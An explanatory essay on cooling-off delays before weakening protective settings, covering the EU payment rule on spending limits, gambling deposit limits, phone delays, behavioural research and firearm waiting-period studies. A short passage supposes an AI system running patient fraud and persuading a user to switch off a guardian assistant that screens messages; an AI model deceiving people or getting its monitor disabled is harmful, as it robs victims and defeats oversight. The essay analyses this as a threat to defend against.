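# Cooling-off delays on loosening protective settings, and their value against patient AI attackers

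## What is a cooling-off delay on a protective setting?

A cooling-off delay is a fixed wait between a request to weaken a protection and the change taking effect. Banks, phone makers and gambling operators use these delays to guard against fraud, theft and impulsive decisions. Suppose a bank customer can transfer at most €1,000 a day out of her account. At 10 a.m. a man calls, claims to work in the bank's fraud department, and tells her that criminals are emptying her account and she must move her €20,000 savings to a "safe account" at once. He then talks her through raising the limit in the banking app. If the bank applies the new limit immediately, she could lose all €20,000 within minutes. If the bank makes the increase wait four hours, she can lose at most €1,000 before 2 p.m., and in that time she might discover the fraud by calling her daughter or reading a message from the bank.

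Identity checks do little against this caller, because the customer herself is tapping the screen, using her own password and fingerprint. This crime is usually called authorised push payment fraud, in which the attacker deceives the victim into sending the money herself. A delay does not have to distinguish an honest request from a coaxed one, because it holds up both.

The customer's transfer limit is a protective setting, which is a limit, lock, filter or screening program that stops or restricts harmful actions until someone changes it. A change that weakens such a setting is a loosening, and one that strengthens it is a tightening. Designers usually let a tightening take effect at once but delay a loosening, because a limit that is too low for an afternoon is a nuisance, while one that is too high for the same time can cost someone their savings, which they may never recover.

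The Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* apply this asymmetry to online gambling in Britain. Operators must let customers limit how much they deposit over a day, a week or a month. When a customer lowers the limit, the operator must apply the change immediately, barring a technical failure. When a customer asks to raise it, the operator must wait at least 24 hours, and may then raise it only if the customer comes back and confirms the request. The rule protects customers from decisions they make during a losing streak, rather than from fraudsters.

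Delays of this kind can apply to a setting, a single transaction or a physical object, and the evidence for one does not automatically carry over to another. A delay on a setting applies to everyone who asks for the change, whether or not the bank suspects anything. A hold is a delay that an institution places on a particular transaction because it suspects fraud, so it depends on the institution noticing something. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Summary Note on fraud prevention* (2025), a working paper from negotiations among national governments, includes a proposal for such holds. Automated monitoring could trigger the first suspension of a payment, but the bank would then have to notify the customer and assess the case before deciding. Delays on objects include the wait of several days that some American states require before a gun buyer can collect the weapon. The buyer has no setting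 to change, and the danger may lie in the buyer's own state of mind. Some crypto wallets use a time lock, a delay that software or cryptography enforces and no employee can waive.

### The European rule on spending limits

The European Union is close to making a delay on settings compulsory for banks and other payment firms. Article 51 of the final compromise text of its Payment Services Regulation, dated 17 April 2026, covers the delay (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The measure is meant to counter telephone fraud. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, describes a fraudster who convinces a victim to raise a spending limit and can then immediately take a much larger sum. According to the recital, a delay would give the customer "time to realise" what is happening, though it cites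 no measurements to support this.

Under Article 51, a bank must let its customers set a maximum for each means of payment, per transaction or over a period such as a day. If a payment would exceed the maximum, the bank must refuse it and explain how to change the limit. A customer who asks for a higher limit remotely, for instance through the app, must pass strong customer authentication, which means proving identity with at least two independent elements such as a phone and a fingerprint. The bank must immediately notify the customer that someone has requested a change. The increase takes effect four hours later, and the bank sends a second notice. Unlike the gambling rule, Article 51 does not require the customer to confirm the change after the wait, so the higher limit takes effect even if the customer does nothing.

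Customers may also shorten or lengthen the delay, or opt out of it altogether, but any such change is itself subject to the delay already in place. Without this rule, the caller could have his victim switch off the delay at 10:00, raise the limit at 10:02 and send the money at 10:03. With it, an opt-out requested at 10:00 takes effect at 14:00, the same time as an ordinary increase requested at 10:00. In general, if raising the limit takes *d* hours and removing the delay takes *r* hours, an attacker needs to wait only for the smaller of the two, so a delay that can be cancelled immediately has an effective length of zero. Article 51 avoids this by setting *r* equal to *d*.

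An earlier draft set a maximum delay of twelve hours and no minimum. A few member states objected that a bank could then choose a delay of zero, which would make the cooling-off period redundant (Council of the EU, *Presidency Discussion Note on fraud prevention*, 2025). The next draft dropped the maximum and set a minimum of six hours. Some member states found six hours excessive, and others feared that a bank could now impose an unlimited delay, so the draft after that set a range of four to twelve hours. Two member states also pointed out that changes to the delay needed a waiting period, just as opt-outs did, according to the Council of the EU's note of May 2025. Otherwise a fraudster could leave the delay switched on and have the victim cut it to an hour. The 2026 text drops the range and sets the delay at four hours unless the customer changes it.

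The finished rule still has gaps. The opt-out means an attacker has to wait only once. If a customer opts out on Monday, every later increase is immediate, so a caller who rings back on Tuesday faces no delay, though the bank must send a notice when the customer opts out. The delay also does nothing for a customer whose limit was already high, or who never set one. The May 2025 draft would have required banks and customers to agree on a limit, partly because governments thought this might prompt people to choose a sensible figure, but the 2026 text only requires the bank to offer one. Because every adjustment to the delay has to wait, a customer who wants to lengthen it from four hours to a day must also wait four hours, even though that change tightens the protection.

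Article 51 has a second delay, for banking apps. When someone remotely activates the bank's app on a device, the activation takes four hours to take effect, and the customer has the same right to adjust the delay or opt out, with the same wait on doing so. This delay addresses a different threat. Some member states had described fraudsters who already held the customer's credentials and had hijacked the channel through which the bank sends its activation link, so that further authentication would not stop them. The bank must therefore announce the activation through different communication channels, with instructions for a customer who did not install the app, and must cut the app off without undue delay once the customer reports it. Article 51 requires this independent notice, sent over a channel the attacker does not control, only for app activations. For a change of spending limit, the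 bank has to notify the customer only "in an agreed manner", which could be a message inside the same app that a caller is directing the victim through.

Neither the delay nor the notices apply when a new customer opens an account through the app, since there is no money to steal yet and the bank has no verified contact details to write to. Branch staff can also activate the app on a customer's device without the wait. The rule on raising limits covers only remote increases, not those made in person at a branch.

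None of this is in force. The Council adopted its formal position on the regulation on 29 October 2026, according to The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The European Parliament's economic affairs committee has since approved the text by 45 votes to two, and the full Parliament is due to vote on about 14 December, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Parliament can still amend or reject the text, but only with an absolute majority of its members. Most of the regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, so if it is published in the first quarter of 2027, banks will have to comply starting sometime between November 2028 and January 2029. This section uses the April article numbers, some of which have since changed. The check on payees' names has moved from Article 50 to Article 51, so the provisions on limits are probably now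 in Article 52.

### Delays on phones

Apple already uses a delay of this kind on the iPhone, against a different crime. A thief watches someone type a passcode in a bar, takes the phone, and uses the passcode to change the owner's Apple account password, which locks the owner out. According to Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone*, when the phone is away from familiar places such as home or work, anyone changing a critical setting must first pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour, and pass the check again. The passcode can't be used instead. The delayed changes include changing the account password, the phone's passcode, the stored faces and fingerprints, and the trusted devices on the account. Turning off Stolen Device Protection is also delayed, for the same reason that a European customer's opt-out has to wait.

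The hour gives the owner time to borrow another device and mark the phone as lost. Apple has also blocked changes to these settings through its account website, which would have been the obvious way around the delay. By default, the extra steps don't apply in familiar places, and the phone may end a wait early if it detects that it has arrived in one. This default makes sense against a thief, who is unlikely to be in the owner's home, but much less sense against a persuasive caller, because the victim may well be at home and the victim's face will pass both checks. Users who want the delay everywhere can choose "Always" in the settings.

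Google designed its cooling-off delay to counter phone scammers. The company is introducing a rule that Android apps must come from developers who have registered their identity, but users can still install other apps through a process it calls the advanced flow. Google describes scammers who threaten financial ruin or harm to a relative, stay on the phone, and coach the victim past each security warning before the victim can think or ask for help. The advanced flow is meant to interrupt that conversation. The user opens a menu intended for developers, turns on the permission, unlocks the phone again, and confirms that nobody is pressuring them. The phone then restarts, which cuts off any call or remote-access session. After 24 hours, the user can return, authenticate again, and allow apps from unregistered developers for either seven days or indefinitely.

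Google began rolling out this delay in August 2026, according to Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026), ahead of the registration rule's first enforcement on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Pogorelec's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026) reports that the worldwide extension starts in January 2027. A user who turns the permission off can turn it back on within ten minutes without a new wait, and installation through ADB, a tool that developers use to control a phone by typed commands, skips the procedure. A user who has already chosen "indefinitely" also has no waiting period if a scammer calls later.

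Google is unusually explicit about the assumption behind the 24-hour delay. Sameer Samat, who heads Android, told Ars Technica that in that time it becomes "much harder for attackers to persist their attack" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). This is the company's expectation, and it concerns attackers who would struggle to keep an attack going for a day.

### Who has to wait

How much a delay achieves depends on what the attacker holds and how its usefulness changes over time. A thief with stolen credentials or a stolen phone acts without the victim's knowledge. The victim has not been deceived and will object on learning of the change, so a delay combined with a notice that reaches the victim is a serious obstacle. Apple's one-hour delay and the European delay on activating a banking app suit this case well.

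A fraudster who coaches the victim live, giving directions as the victim acts, needs the victim's undivided attention, which is hard to keep. During a long wait, panic fades and people hang up to do other things, such as collecting their children from school. The caller must either stay on the line for the whole wait or ring back and start again with someone who has had hours to reconsider. The Android delay and the European delay on spending limits are based on the expectation that most such callers will fail. Whether bank delays have actually reduced fraud is a separate empirical question.

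Other fraudsters don't rely on panic. In romance baiting, the attacker builds affection or friendship over weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment. An attacker who has already waited that long can presumably wait one more day, and the victim, who thinks the investment is her own idea, may treat the bank's delay as red tape. The European regulation offers these victims little if the delay fails to stop the payment. According to The Paypers, the regulation's new refund right covers people deceived by a fraudster impersonating their own bank, but not victims of investment or romance scams.

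An AI system could run the same kind of fraud, and waiting would be easier for it. A human fraudster has to sleep and can't reassure every victim at once, whereas software can reply at any hour and keep up many conversations simultaneously. A patient attacker, whether a human romance fraudster or an AI system, is one who can wait out the delay and stay in contact with the victim throughout. How well an AI system can keep a person's trust during the delay is an empirical question.

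Such an attacker may most want to loosen a setting that monitors the attacker, such as a guardian program. This is software, possibly an AI system, that screens messages or actions on a user's behalf and that the user can switch off. Google's Play Protect, a simple example, scans Android phones for malicious apps. The Hacker News describes how criminals could trick people who install unverified apps into granting the privileges needed to turn it off. Article 51 would not help here because it covers spending limits and banking apps.

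Suppose a more capable guardian, an assistant, reads a man's incoming messages and warns him about likely fraud. It flags a woman he has been writing to for two months. She is hurt, tells him the assistant is obviously faulty, and asks him to turn it off. If the switch works at once, she has removed the only safeguard that had flagged her. If switching off takes a day, the assistant keeps reading and warning for that day, and it also reads the messages in which she urges him to go through with it. She, or the AI system writing in her name, also has that day to keep him from changing his mind.

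## Why would waiting protect anyone?

A delay protects someone only if something else happens during it. The bank customer whose caller wants her €20,000 in a "safe account" will send the money at 2 p.m. instead of 10 a.m. if she still has the same fear, the same caller and the same information. Five main things could happen in the meantime to protect her.

Her fear may subside during the wait without anyone else's help, but this protects her only if fear was driving the request and the caller can't frighten her again when the wait ends.

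The wait may also interrupt live coaching, provided the caller can't resume it afterwards. The interruption does little if the person being coached already knows what to do and wants to do it.

A delay gives someone time to discover the deception. The target might notice an odd phrase in a text message, or her daughter might ask why she is moving her savings. The discovery rate is the chance per hour that the target, another person or the bank recognises the attack. It depends on whether clues exist and whether they reach someone who will act on them. A caller who tells the target to keep the matter secret is trying to lower this rate.

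The bank may use the time to investigate, or to cancel a payment it hasn't yet sent. It might learn, for example, that other customers have complained about the receiving account. This can work even when the victim is completely convinced, provided the bank has the power to refuse her and the attacker has left traces the bank can see.

Finally, waiting makes an attack take more work and raises the attacker's risk. A man who spends four hours calming one victim isn't calling others, and the longer he stays in contact, the more time there is to trace him or block his accounts. Some attacks stop being worth the trouble. This assumes that the attacker's time is scarce and that he has something to lose, which may not hold for an AI system.

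### States that pass

*Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) offers a theory of why people should wait until they have calmed down. Visceral factors, Loewenstein's term for hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, craving, moods and emotions, feel good or bad in themselves and also change how much a person wants other things. At low intensity people handle them sensibly, as when someone who is a little sleepy leaves work early. At high intensity they crowd out almost every other goal, and attention narrows to whatever would relieve the state, to the present moment, and to oneself. On this account, a terrified bank customer would give up a great deal for the relief from fear that the caller offers.

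Visceral factors change faster than a person's settled tastes, so a delay may outlast them. Loewenstein observes that con men, high-pressure salespeople and cults all insist on immediate action, presumably because they know that these states fade. He offers this as a plausible explanation of their tactics, not a measured result, and a bank can't use it to choose between a one-hour and a 24-hour delay.

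He also argues that people underestimate how strongly such states will affect them. If so, customers are poor judges of whether they need a delay. Someone calmly setting up a banking app may regard a four-hour wait as a nuisance and opt out, because she can't imagine how she would behave with a frightening stranger on the phone.

A related theory concerns temptation and present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens right now. Harvard Magazine's *Purse Strings of the Heart* gives the example that most people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, yet prefer two apples in 100 days to one in 99. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), the economist David Laibson used this tendency to explain why people might benefit from savings they can't reach immediately.

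In simplified form, a person in his model values the present and future as follows:

U = u(c₀) + β[δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …]

The term u(c) is her satisfaction from what she consumes in each period. The factor δ, slightly below 1, represents ordinary impatience and applies once for each period of delay. The factor β, also below 1, is a single extra discount on everything after the current period. She can hold a liquid asset, which she can spend at once, or an illiquid one, which she must start selling one period before she gets the money. Borrowing against the illiquid asset also takes a period. Otherwise she could borrow and spend immediately, just as a bank customer could evade a delay if she could cancel it at once.

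The values Laibson uses to plot the function, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, illustrate how the delay works. Suppose a period is one day, and a saver would get 100 units of satisfaction immediately from spending her savings on an impulse, or 130 units a day later from leaving them alone.

- If she can spend the money now, the impulse is worth 100 to her and restraint is worth 0.6 × 0.99 × 130, or about 77. She spends it.
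- If she must give a day's notice, the impulse is worth 0.6 × 0.99 × 100, or about 59, and restraint is worth 0.6 × 0.99² × 130, or about 76. She leaves the money where it is.

With the delay, the extra penalty β falls on both options, so it no longer affects the choice. The delay protects her when she decides whether to ask for the money, so she doesn't have to change her mind during the wait. In Loewenstein's account, by contrast, a person may make the request in a panic and regret it an hour later. Laibson also warns that financial innovation can make people worse off by giving them "too much" liquidity, because assets that are hard to sell protect them from their impulses.

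### Beliefs that last

The tempted saver knows the facts but briefly wants the wrong thing, whereas the bank customer rightly wants to keep her savings but has the facts wrong. If she believes that a transfer will protect her €20,000 and that doing nothing will lose it, she will prefer the transfer at 10 a.m. and still prefer it at 2 p.m. A delay can correct a temporary preference, but it can correct a false belief only if new information arrives in the meantime.

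Sometimes the delay itself produces evidence against a scam caller's story. If he said that criminals would empty the account within minutes, and the money is still there four hours later, he was wrong. He can avoid this problem by telling a story that allows for waiting, such as one about an investment that is supposed to grow over several months, which looks no less plausible after a day.

Present bias could even make a delay counterproductive when the payment is for a fake investment. Suppose a victim of romance baiting believes that giving up 100 units of satisfaction today will bring her 130 tomorrow. If the money leaves at once, she weighs a loss of 100 against a gain of about 77 and declines. If she gives the instruction today but the bank sends the money tomorrow, with the promised return a day after that, she weighs a loss of about 59 against a gain of about 76 and agrees. This example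 extrapolates from Laibson's model, which does not address fraud, and it applies only to a payment that goes out automatically after the wait. If the delay is on raising her transfer limit, she must still send the money herself afterwards, and she will feel the full loss then.

### Experiments on waiting

Laboratory experiments have tested whether a passing emotion changes decisions, though mostly with anger rather than fear. Two of them use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Turning down €1 out of €10 therefore costs the responder €1, but people often reject offers they consider insulting.

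In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) ran the game with 168 students in Maastricht. Half the responders decided as soon as they saw the offer. The others saw the offer, spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire, and then decided. Among responders offered €1, nobody accepted immediately, but 66% accepted after the delay. For offers of €2, acceptance rose from 16% to 75%. The questionnaires asked about favourite colours, intelligence-test problems or social justice, and the topic made no significant difference. The effect is large, but each version had only 42 responders, and only some of them received low offers, so the percentages are based on few decisions.

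A larger experiment with a longer wait found a much smaller effect. In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) recruited 1,250 people online. Proposers could offer either an even split of 10 units or 8 for themselves and 2 for the responder. Responders learned only after deciding that they could revise their decision 24 hours later. One group played for cash, at €1 per unit. The other played for lottery tickets with the same expected value, each with a small chance of winning €500, which was meant to make the stakes feel higher.

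| Stakes | People offered the 8:2 split | Rejected at first | Rejected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery tickets | 112 | 27.7% | 20.5% |
| Cash | 94 | 42.6% | 39.4% |

The fall was statistically significant only in the lottery group. Some people moved the other way, from accepting to rejecting. Of the 206 people who received the unequal offer, 29 changed their decision in either direction, so about 86% kept their original decision.

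The experiments differ in several ways, including the stakes, but it matters especially for settings that Grimm and Mengel's responders hadn't committed themselves before the wait, while those in the online experiment had already given an answer. Oechssler and colleagues point out that people may be reluctant to reverse a decision, which would make the effect of cooling off look smaller. A customer waiting for a higher transfer limit has also committed herself, by asking for it.

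Neither experiment involved deception, and nobody tried to influence the responders during the wait. In the online experiment, only one person who changed their mind had discussed it with anyone, and that person said the conversation made no difference. The results therefore come close to showing the effect of time alone.

They also show people becoming more willing to accept a bad offer. Accepting is sensible in the game, where €1 is better than nothing. But if a person first reacts to a stranger's request with irritation or suspicion, a delay could weaken that reaction too. Whether a delay protects someone therefore depends on whether their first reaction was mistaken.

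One experiment studied a situation closer to bank fraud, but it didn't test an enforced wait. In *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) gave British adults a simulated banking app and three payment requests, one of them fraudulent. With a standard app, 22% made the fraudulent payment. Only 4% did when the app warned them about risky payments and offered prominent buttons to cancel, save the payment for later or call the bank. Legitimate payments also fell, from 57% to 50%. Because participants saw the buttons together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of being able to postpone.

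### Rights to cancel

Consumer law has had its own "cooling-off periods" for decades. In many American sales, the buyer can cancel within three days of signing. The idea is that a customer who bought an encyclopedia to make a salesman leave her home will reconsider once he has gone.

*Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) separates waiting periods, which put time between a choice and the action, from laws that let consumers undo a purchase. A buyer with a right to cancel is already bound and must get out, whereas during a delay the purchase or loosening of a setting hasn't happened yet. The difference is large in fraud, because a legitimate seller can return a payment but a thief will not.

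Few buyers seem to use the right to cancel. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern 2014), research assistants called 1,875 American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors. Of the 200 that answered questions, 155 gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Among those, 35% said buyers never cancelled within the three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. A 1981 survey of more than 1,400 people for the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, found no one who had used the agency's three-day rule.

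Low use could mean that customers were happy. In the 1981 survey, only 28 buyers described themselves as less than very satisfied. The right might also deter bad sellers, in which case few people would need it. Sovern thinks this is unlikely, because sellers have little to fear from cancellations that almost never happen. He was less definite in Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), where he said low use might mean that businesses were offering better deals or that the right was doing no good. His survey can't settle the question, because nearly 90% of the businesses called didn't take part, and those using the worst sales tactics may have been the least willing to talk.

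Some of the likely reasons for low use apply to bank delays too. People tend to leave things as they are, and after making a decision they look for reasons to believe it was right. Many also don't learn that they made a mistake until the period is over, Sovern told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract*, 2014). In the 1981 survey, about 82% of buyers received their goods only after the three days had passed, so those whom the salesman had misled about quality had little evidence of it while they could still cancel. The victim of a fake investment is in a similar position if the fraud becomes obvious only when she tries to withdraw her money.

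A right to cancel may help close a sale. In Sovern's survey, 31% of the sellers who answered the question thought buyers were more willing to sign because they could back out, although 58% disagreed. A fraudster could use a bank's delay in the same way, by telling the victim she can agree now and change her mind within four hours.

The effect of inertia depends on what happens if the customer does nothing. In *Knowing when to Quit*, Letzler, Sandler and colleagues (2017) studied people whom a telemarketer had enrolled in a fraudulent subscription program. After the Federal Trade Commission sued, a court order split them into two groups. Some received letters saying their membership would end unless they acted to keep it, and 99.8% of them left the program. Others had to cancel the membership themselves, and only about 36% did. Hardly anyone kept the subscription when keeping it required action,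 so most of those who failed to cancel probably didn't want it. People in poorer neighbourhoods were 23% less likely to cancel actively than those in richer ones, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

The European rule on spending limits has a weaker default than the British gambling rule because it lets a higher limit take effect automatically, whereas the British rule keeps the lower limit in place until the customer comes back to confirm the change. A confirmation step won't stop a victim who still believes the attacker's story, but it will protect some who have lost interest or begun to doubt it and would never have got round to cancelling.

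Paul Harrison, in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work*, proposes a similar rule for sales in the home. The contract would lapse unless the buyer contacted the company to confirm it 24 to 48 hours after signing. In his online experiment with 759 people, nobody who had to make contact themselves changed their original choice, even though a better alternative was available. When someone contacted participants and asked them, 30% switched, according to *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016), a brief from Consumer Action Law Centre, the advocacy group that commissioned the work. A bank's message asking a customer to confirm a higher limit might likewise prompt the customer to reconsider.

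Harrison adds that his rule would work best if the seller couldn't contact the buyer during the wait. A regulator can impose that condition on a company selling educational software, but a bank can't stop a fraudster from phoning a customer, or stop the customer from calling a fraudster she regards as a friend.

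## What do firearm waiting periods show?

Some American states make gun buyers wait before collecting the weapon, to give anyone who is suicidal or furious time to calm down. Usually nobody is urging the buyer to act on those feelings. States have introduced and repealed these waits at different times, so researchers can compare deaths with and without them.

A typical wait lasts two to seven days. Some states have no explicit waiting period but require a permit, which takes time to issue, and researchers usually count both as purchase delays. From February 1994, the federal Brady Act required background checks on people buying handguns from licensed dealers and imposed a five-day wait to allow time for them. An instant check replaced the federal wait in November 1998, and many states then dropped their waits.

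A waiting period can also reduce deaths by discouraging some people from buying a gun at all. The state then has fewer guns, which may prevent deaths months or years later. A fall in deaths after a state adopts a waiting period could therefore reflect either cooling off or fewer guns.

### The dispute over homicide

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, found that waiting periods led to a large reduction in homicide. They recorded every change in handgun waiting periods between 1970 and 2014 and matched the changes with annual deaths in each state. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change in other states over the same years. For example, if gun homicides fell from 6 to 4.5 per 100,000 people in a state that adopted a wait, and from 6 to 5.4 in states that didn't,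 the first state would presumably have reached 5.4 without the law. The estimated effect of the wait is therefore the difference between 5.4 and 4.5, a reduction of about 17%.

With many states and years, the comparison becomes an equation:

rₛₜ = αₛ + λₜ + βWₛₜ + γBₛₜ + δ′Xₛₜ + εₛₜ

Here r is the natural logarithm of the death rate in state s and year t. α captures lasting differences between states, and λ captures whatever affected the whole country that year. W is 1 if the state had a waiting period and 0 if it didn't, and B does the same for background checks. X contains other influences, such as poverty, alcohol consumption and the age of the population, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β is the effect of the waiting period. For gun homicides it was −0.186, a fall of about 17%. The standard error of 0.071 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 5% to 28%.

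Homicides without guns did not change significantly, which suggests that would-be killers did not switch weapons. The method's main weakness is that policing, drug use and many other things also changed at different rates in different states. When the researchers allowed each state to follow its own long-term trend, the estimated fall in gun homicides shrank to about 12% but remained statistically significant.

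The Brady Act provided a separate test because Congress, not each state's legislature, imposed the wait. It created a new waiting period in 19 states, while the others already had one or could check buyers instantly. Comparing these groups from 1990 to 1998, Luca and colleagues again found 17% fewer gun homicides. An earlier study of the Act by Ludwig and Cook had found no significant effect on homicide, but it had counted as newly affected some states that already had waits or used instant checks. Luca and colleagues' 2017 study classified 16 states differently.

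This second test is not fully independent of background checks, because the Brady Act introduced both policies together. A simple comparison that ignored the checks showed a fall of about 10%, which could have been chance. The 17% figure came only from a model that estimated the effects of waiting periods and checks separately.

Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, studied similar laws using data from 1990 to 2013 and found no statistically significant effect on homicide. They also found no effect on killings by spouses and partners, where sudden anger might matter most. One likely reason is that a wait at a gun shop affects only people who buy from gun shops, and about 80% of criminal offenders report getting their guns through private or illegal channels.

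The shorter period can't fully explain the disagreement, because the Brady test in the 2017 study falls within it. The treatment of trends may matter more. American homicide rates had been falling since the early 1990s, and a new law could look effective in a state whose rate was already falling quickly. Edwards and colleagues allowed for separate state trends throughout, but Luca and colleagues could not do so in the Brady test because they had too few years of data from before the law.

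The two studies also used different control variables. Edwards and colleagues controlled for accidental gun deaths, as a rough measure of how many guns a state had. If waits reduce homicide partly by reducing the number of guns, this control could hide some of the benefit. They also found that states with higher past homicide rates were often less likely to adopt a delay, so homicide trends in states with and without delays may have differed from the start. These are plausible explanations, but the two papers don't establish which is right.

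A later study points to a small effect. In *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides*, Koenig and Schindler (2023) examined a six-month nationwide surge in demand for guns in 2012 and 2013. Handgun sales rose less in states that prevented immediate purchases, probably because fewer people bought on impulse, and homicide rates there were about 2% lower than in other states. According to Tilburg University, where Schindler works, the delays prevented domestic homicides in particular, which conflicts with the 2018 study's result for spouses and partners. A 2% effect would be very hard to detect with the 2017 study's methods, which had a margin of error many times larger.

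### Suicide

Researchers agree more about suicide, though not about the size of the effect. Luca and colleagues estimated that waits reduced gun suicides by 7% to 11%. But when they included both control variables and a separate trend for each state, the estimated reduction was only about 1% and no longer statistically significant. Suicides by other means rose by about 5% in that model, and total suicides did not fall. They reported these results in their supplement, but their memo supporting a waiting period in Vermont, *The Case for Handgun Waiting Period Legislation* (2020), gave the 7% to 11% figure without mentioning them.

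Edwards and colleagues found that waiting periods cut gun suicides by 2% to 5%, a smaller but steadier effect, with no significant rise in other suicides. They cite research on how quickly people act on suicidal thoughts, including a study in which 70% of people who survived a nearly fatal attempt had deliberated for less than an hour. Most people who survive an attempt don't later die by suicide, so getting through the crisis usually prevents a suicide rather than delaying it.

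Edwards and colleagues also found that the lower suicide rate seemed to persist for a while after states repealed their delays. This fits the explanation less well, because buyers could then get a gun at once. They suggest that buyers or dealers may not have known the law had changed.

Donohue, Cai and Ravi (2023), in *Age and Suicide Impulsivity*, corrected a problem in the usual statistical method. When states adopt a law at different times, the method sometimes uses an early adopter as the comparison for a later one. This is misleading if the early adopter's law is still having a growing effect, because its suicide rate is changing too. Donohue and colleagues used county data from 1987 to 2019 and compared each state that changed its law only with states that kept the same policy throughout.

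The older method would have shown a 7% fall in firearm suicides among adults, while the corrected one showed 3.3%. The fall was 6.1% among people aged 21 to 34, and smaller and not statistically significant among older adults. Suicides by other means did not change. Donohue and colleagues conclude that suicide is more often impulsive among young adults. They define an impulsive suicide as one that a delay in getting the chosen means could prevent. Their study therefore measures the effect of waiting rather than people's state of mind.

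Studies disagree about how the effect varies with age. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) estimated a 12% fall in firearm suicides overall and a 40% fall among people over 55, the group in which Donohue and colleagues found little effect.

How often people who die by gun suicide used a recently acquired gun gives a rough check on which estimates are plausible. A wait can interrupt a suicidal crisis only if the person has to buy a gun during it, and most people who die by gun suicide use a gun they or their household already had. Edwards and colleagues cite a study in Tennessee and Washington in which about 5% of victims had obtained the gun within the previous two weeks. In a smaller New Hampshire study, at least 8% of the guns had been bought or rented within a week of the death. If those shares are typical, cooling off alone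 could hardly reduce gun suicides by 12%, let alone by 40% in one age group. Either waits also reduce gun ownership over time, or the larger estimates are too high.

The same figures make an effect of 3% look more impressive. If only 5% to 8% of gun suicides involve a newly acquired gun, preventing 3% of all gun suicides would mean preventing roughly 40% to 60% of the deaths that the wait could interrupt. This calculation is crude because it combines data from different places and decades.

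Edwards and colleagues studied laws with waits ranging from 48 hours in Wisconsin to 14 days in Hawaii, and waits of a week or more did not seem to work better than shorter ones. This result is tentative because only a few states changed the length of their waits, but it makes sense if most suicidal crises pass within hours.

Arnold and Priestley found in 2025 that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5% and total suicides by 2%, according to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a wait, where it was harder for buyers to avoid the delay by driving across the border to get a gun.

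RAND, an American research organisation, has spent a decade rating the evidence on gun laws. It excludes simple correlations, such as lower suicide rates in states with waiting periods, because those states may differ in other ways (The Trace, 2020). Its latest review covers 207 studies (RAND, 2026). It finds moderate evidence, one step below its highest rating, that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides (Napoletano, 2026, *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*). It rates the evidence on total suicides and firearm homicides as limited. These ratings describe how confident RAND is that an effect exists, not how large it is.

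### People who need a gun quickly

A waiting period also delays people who want a gun for protection. A woman whose former partner has threatened to kill her may be in the most danger during the wait. Some laws make exceptions, but these may not cover her. New Mexico's seven-day wait exempted police officers, people with concealed-carry permits and sales between close relatives, according to KANW's *Federal judge rules against New Mexico’s 7-day waiting period for gun purchases* (2026).

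There is little direct evidence on how often a wait leaves someone defenceless. Napoletano lists defensive gun use among the major gaps that RAND identified. The homicide studies offer some indirect reassurance. If waits often led to the deaths of people who could have defended themselves, homicides should have risen where states adopted them, but neither Luca and colleagues nor Edwards and colleagues found a rise. However, a larger number of prevented deaths could hide a few additional ones, and death counts leave out beatings, rapes and burglaries that a gun might have stopped.

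If a two-day wait prevents as many suicides as a two-week one, legislators can reduce the risk to threatened buyers by choosing the shorter wait. They could also exempt people who have a court order against an abuser, though some of those buyers may be suicidal too.

### The waits in court

American courts are deciding whether waiting-period laws are constitutional. Evidence on deaths plays little part in the legal test, so a law could save many lives and still be struck down. Under the Supreme Court's *Bruen* decision, a court first asks whether the text of the Second Amendment covers what the law restricts, as Street explains in *The U.S. Fifth Circuit Holds Federal Interstate Handgun Purchase Bans Are Unconstitutional*. If it does, the government must show that the restriction fits the country's historical tradition of firearm regulation.

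In August 2025 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that New Mexico's gun waiting period was probably unconstitutional and found that cooling-off periods "do not fit into any historically grounded exceptions" to the right to bear arms (quoted in Huffman, *Waiting Periods Ruled Unconstitutional*, 2026). A year later the trial judge issued a final judgment that protected only the two people who had sued, and the governor's office said it would almost certainly appeal. In November 2026 the state's attorney general agreed to a much broader order, according to *New Mexico AG Agrees to Broad Injunction Against Gun Waiting Period* (Cam Edwards, 2026), an article on a gun-rights website. A federal court then halted the law (Cam Edwards, *New Mexico's Gun Waiting Period Gets Shut Down in Federal Court*, 2026).

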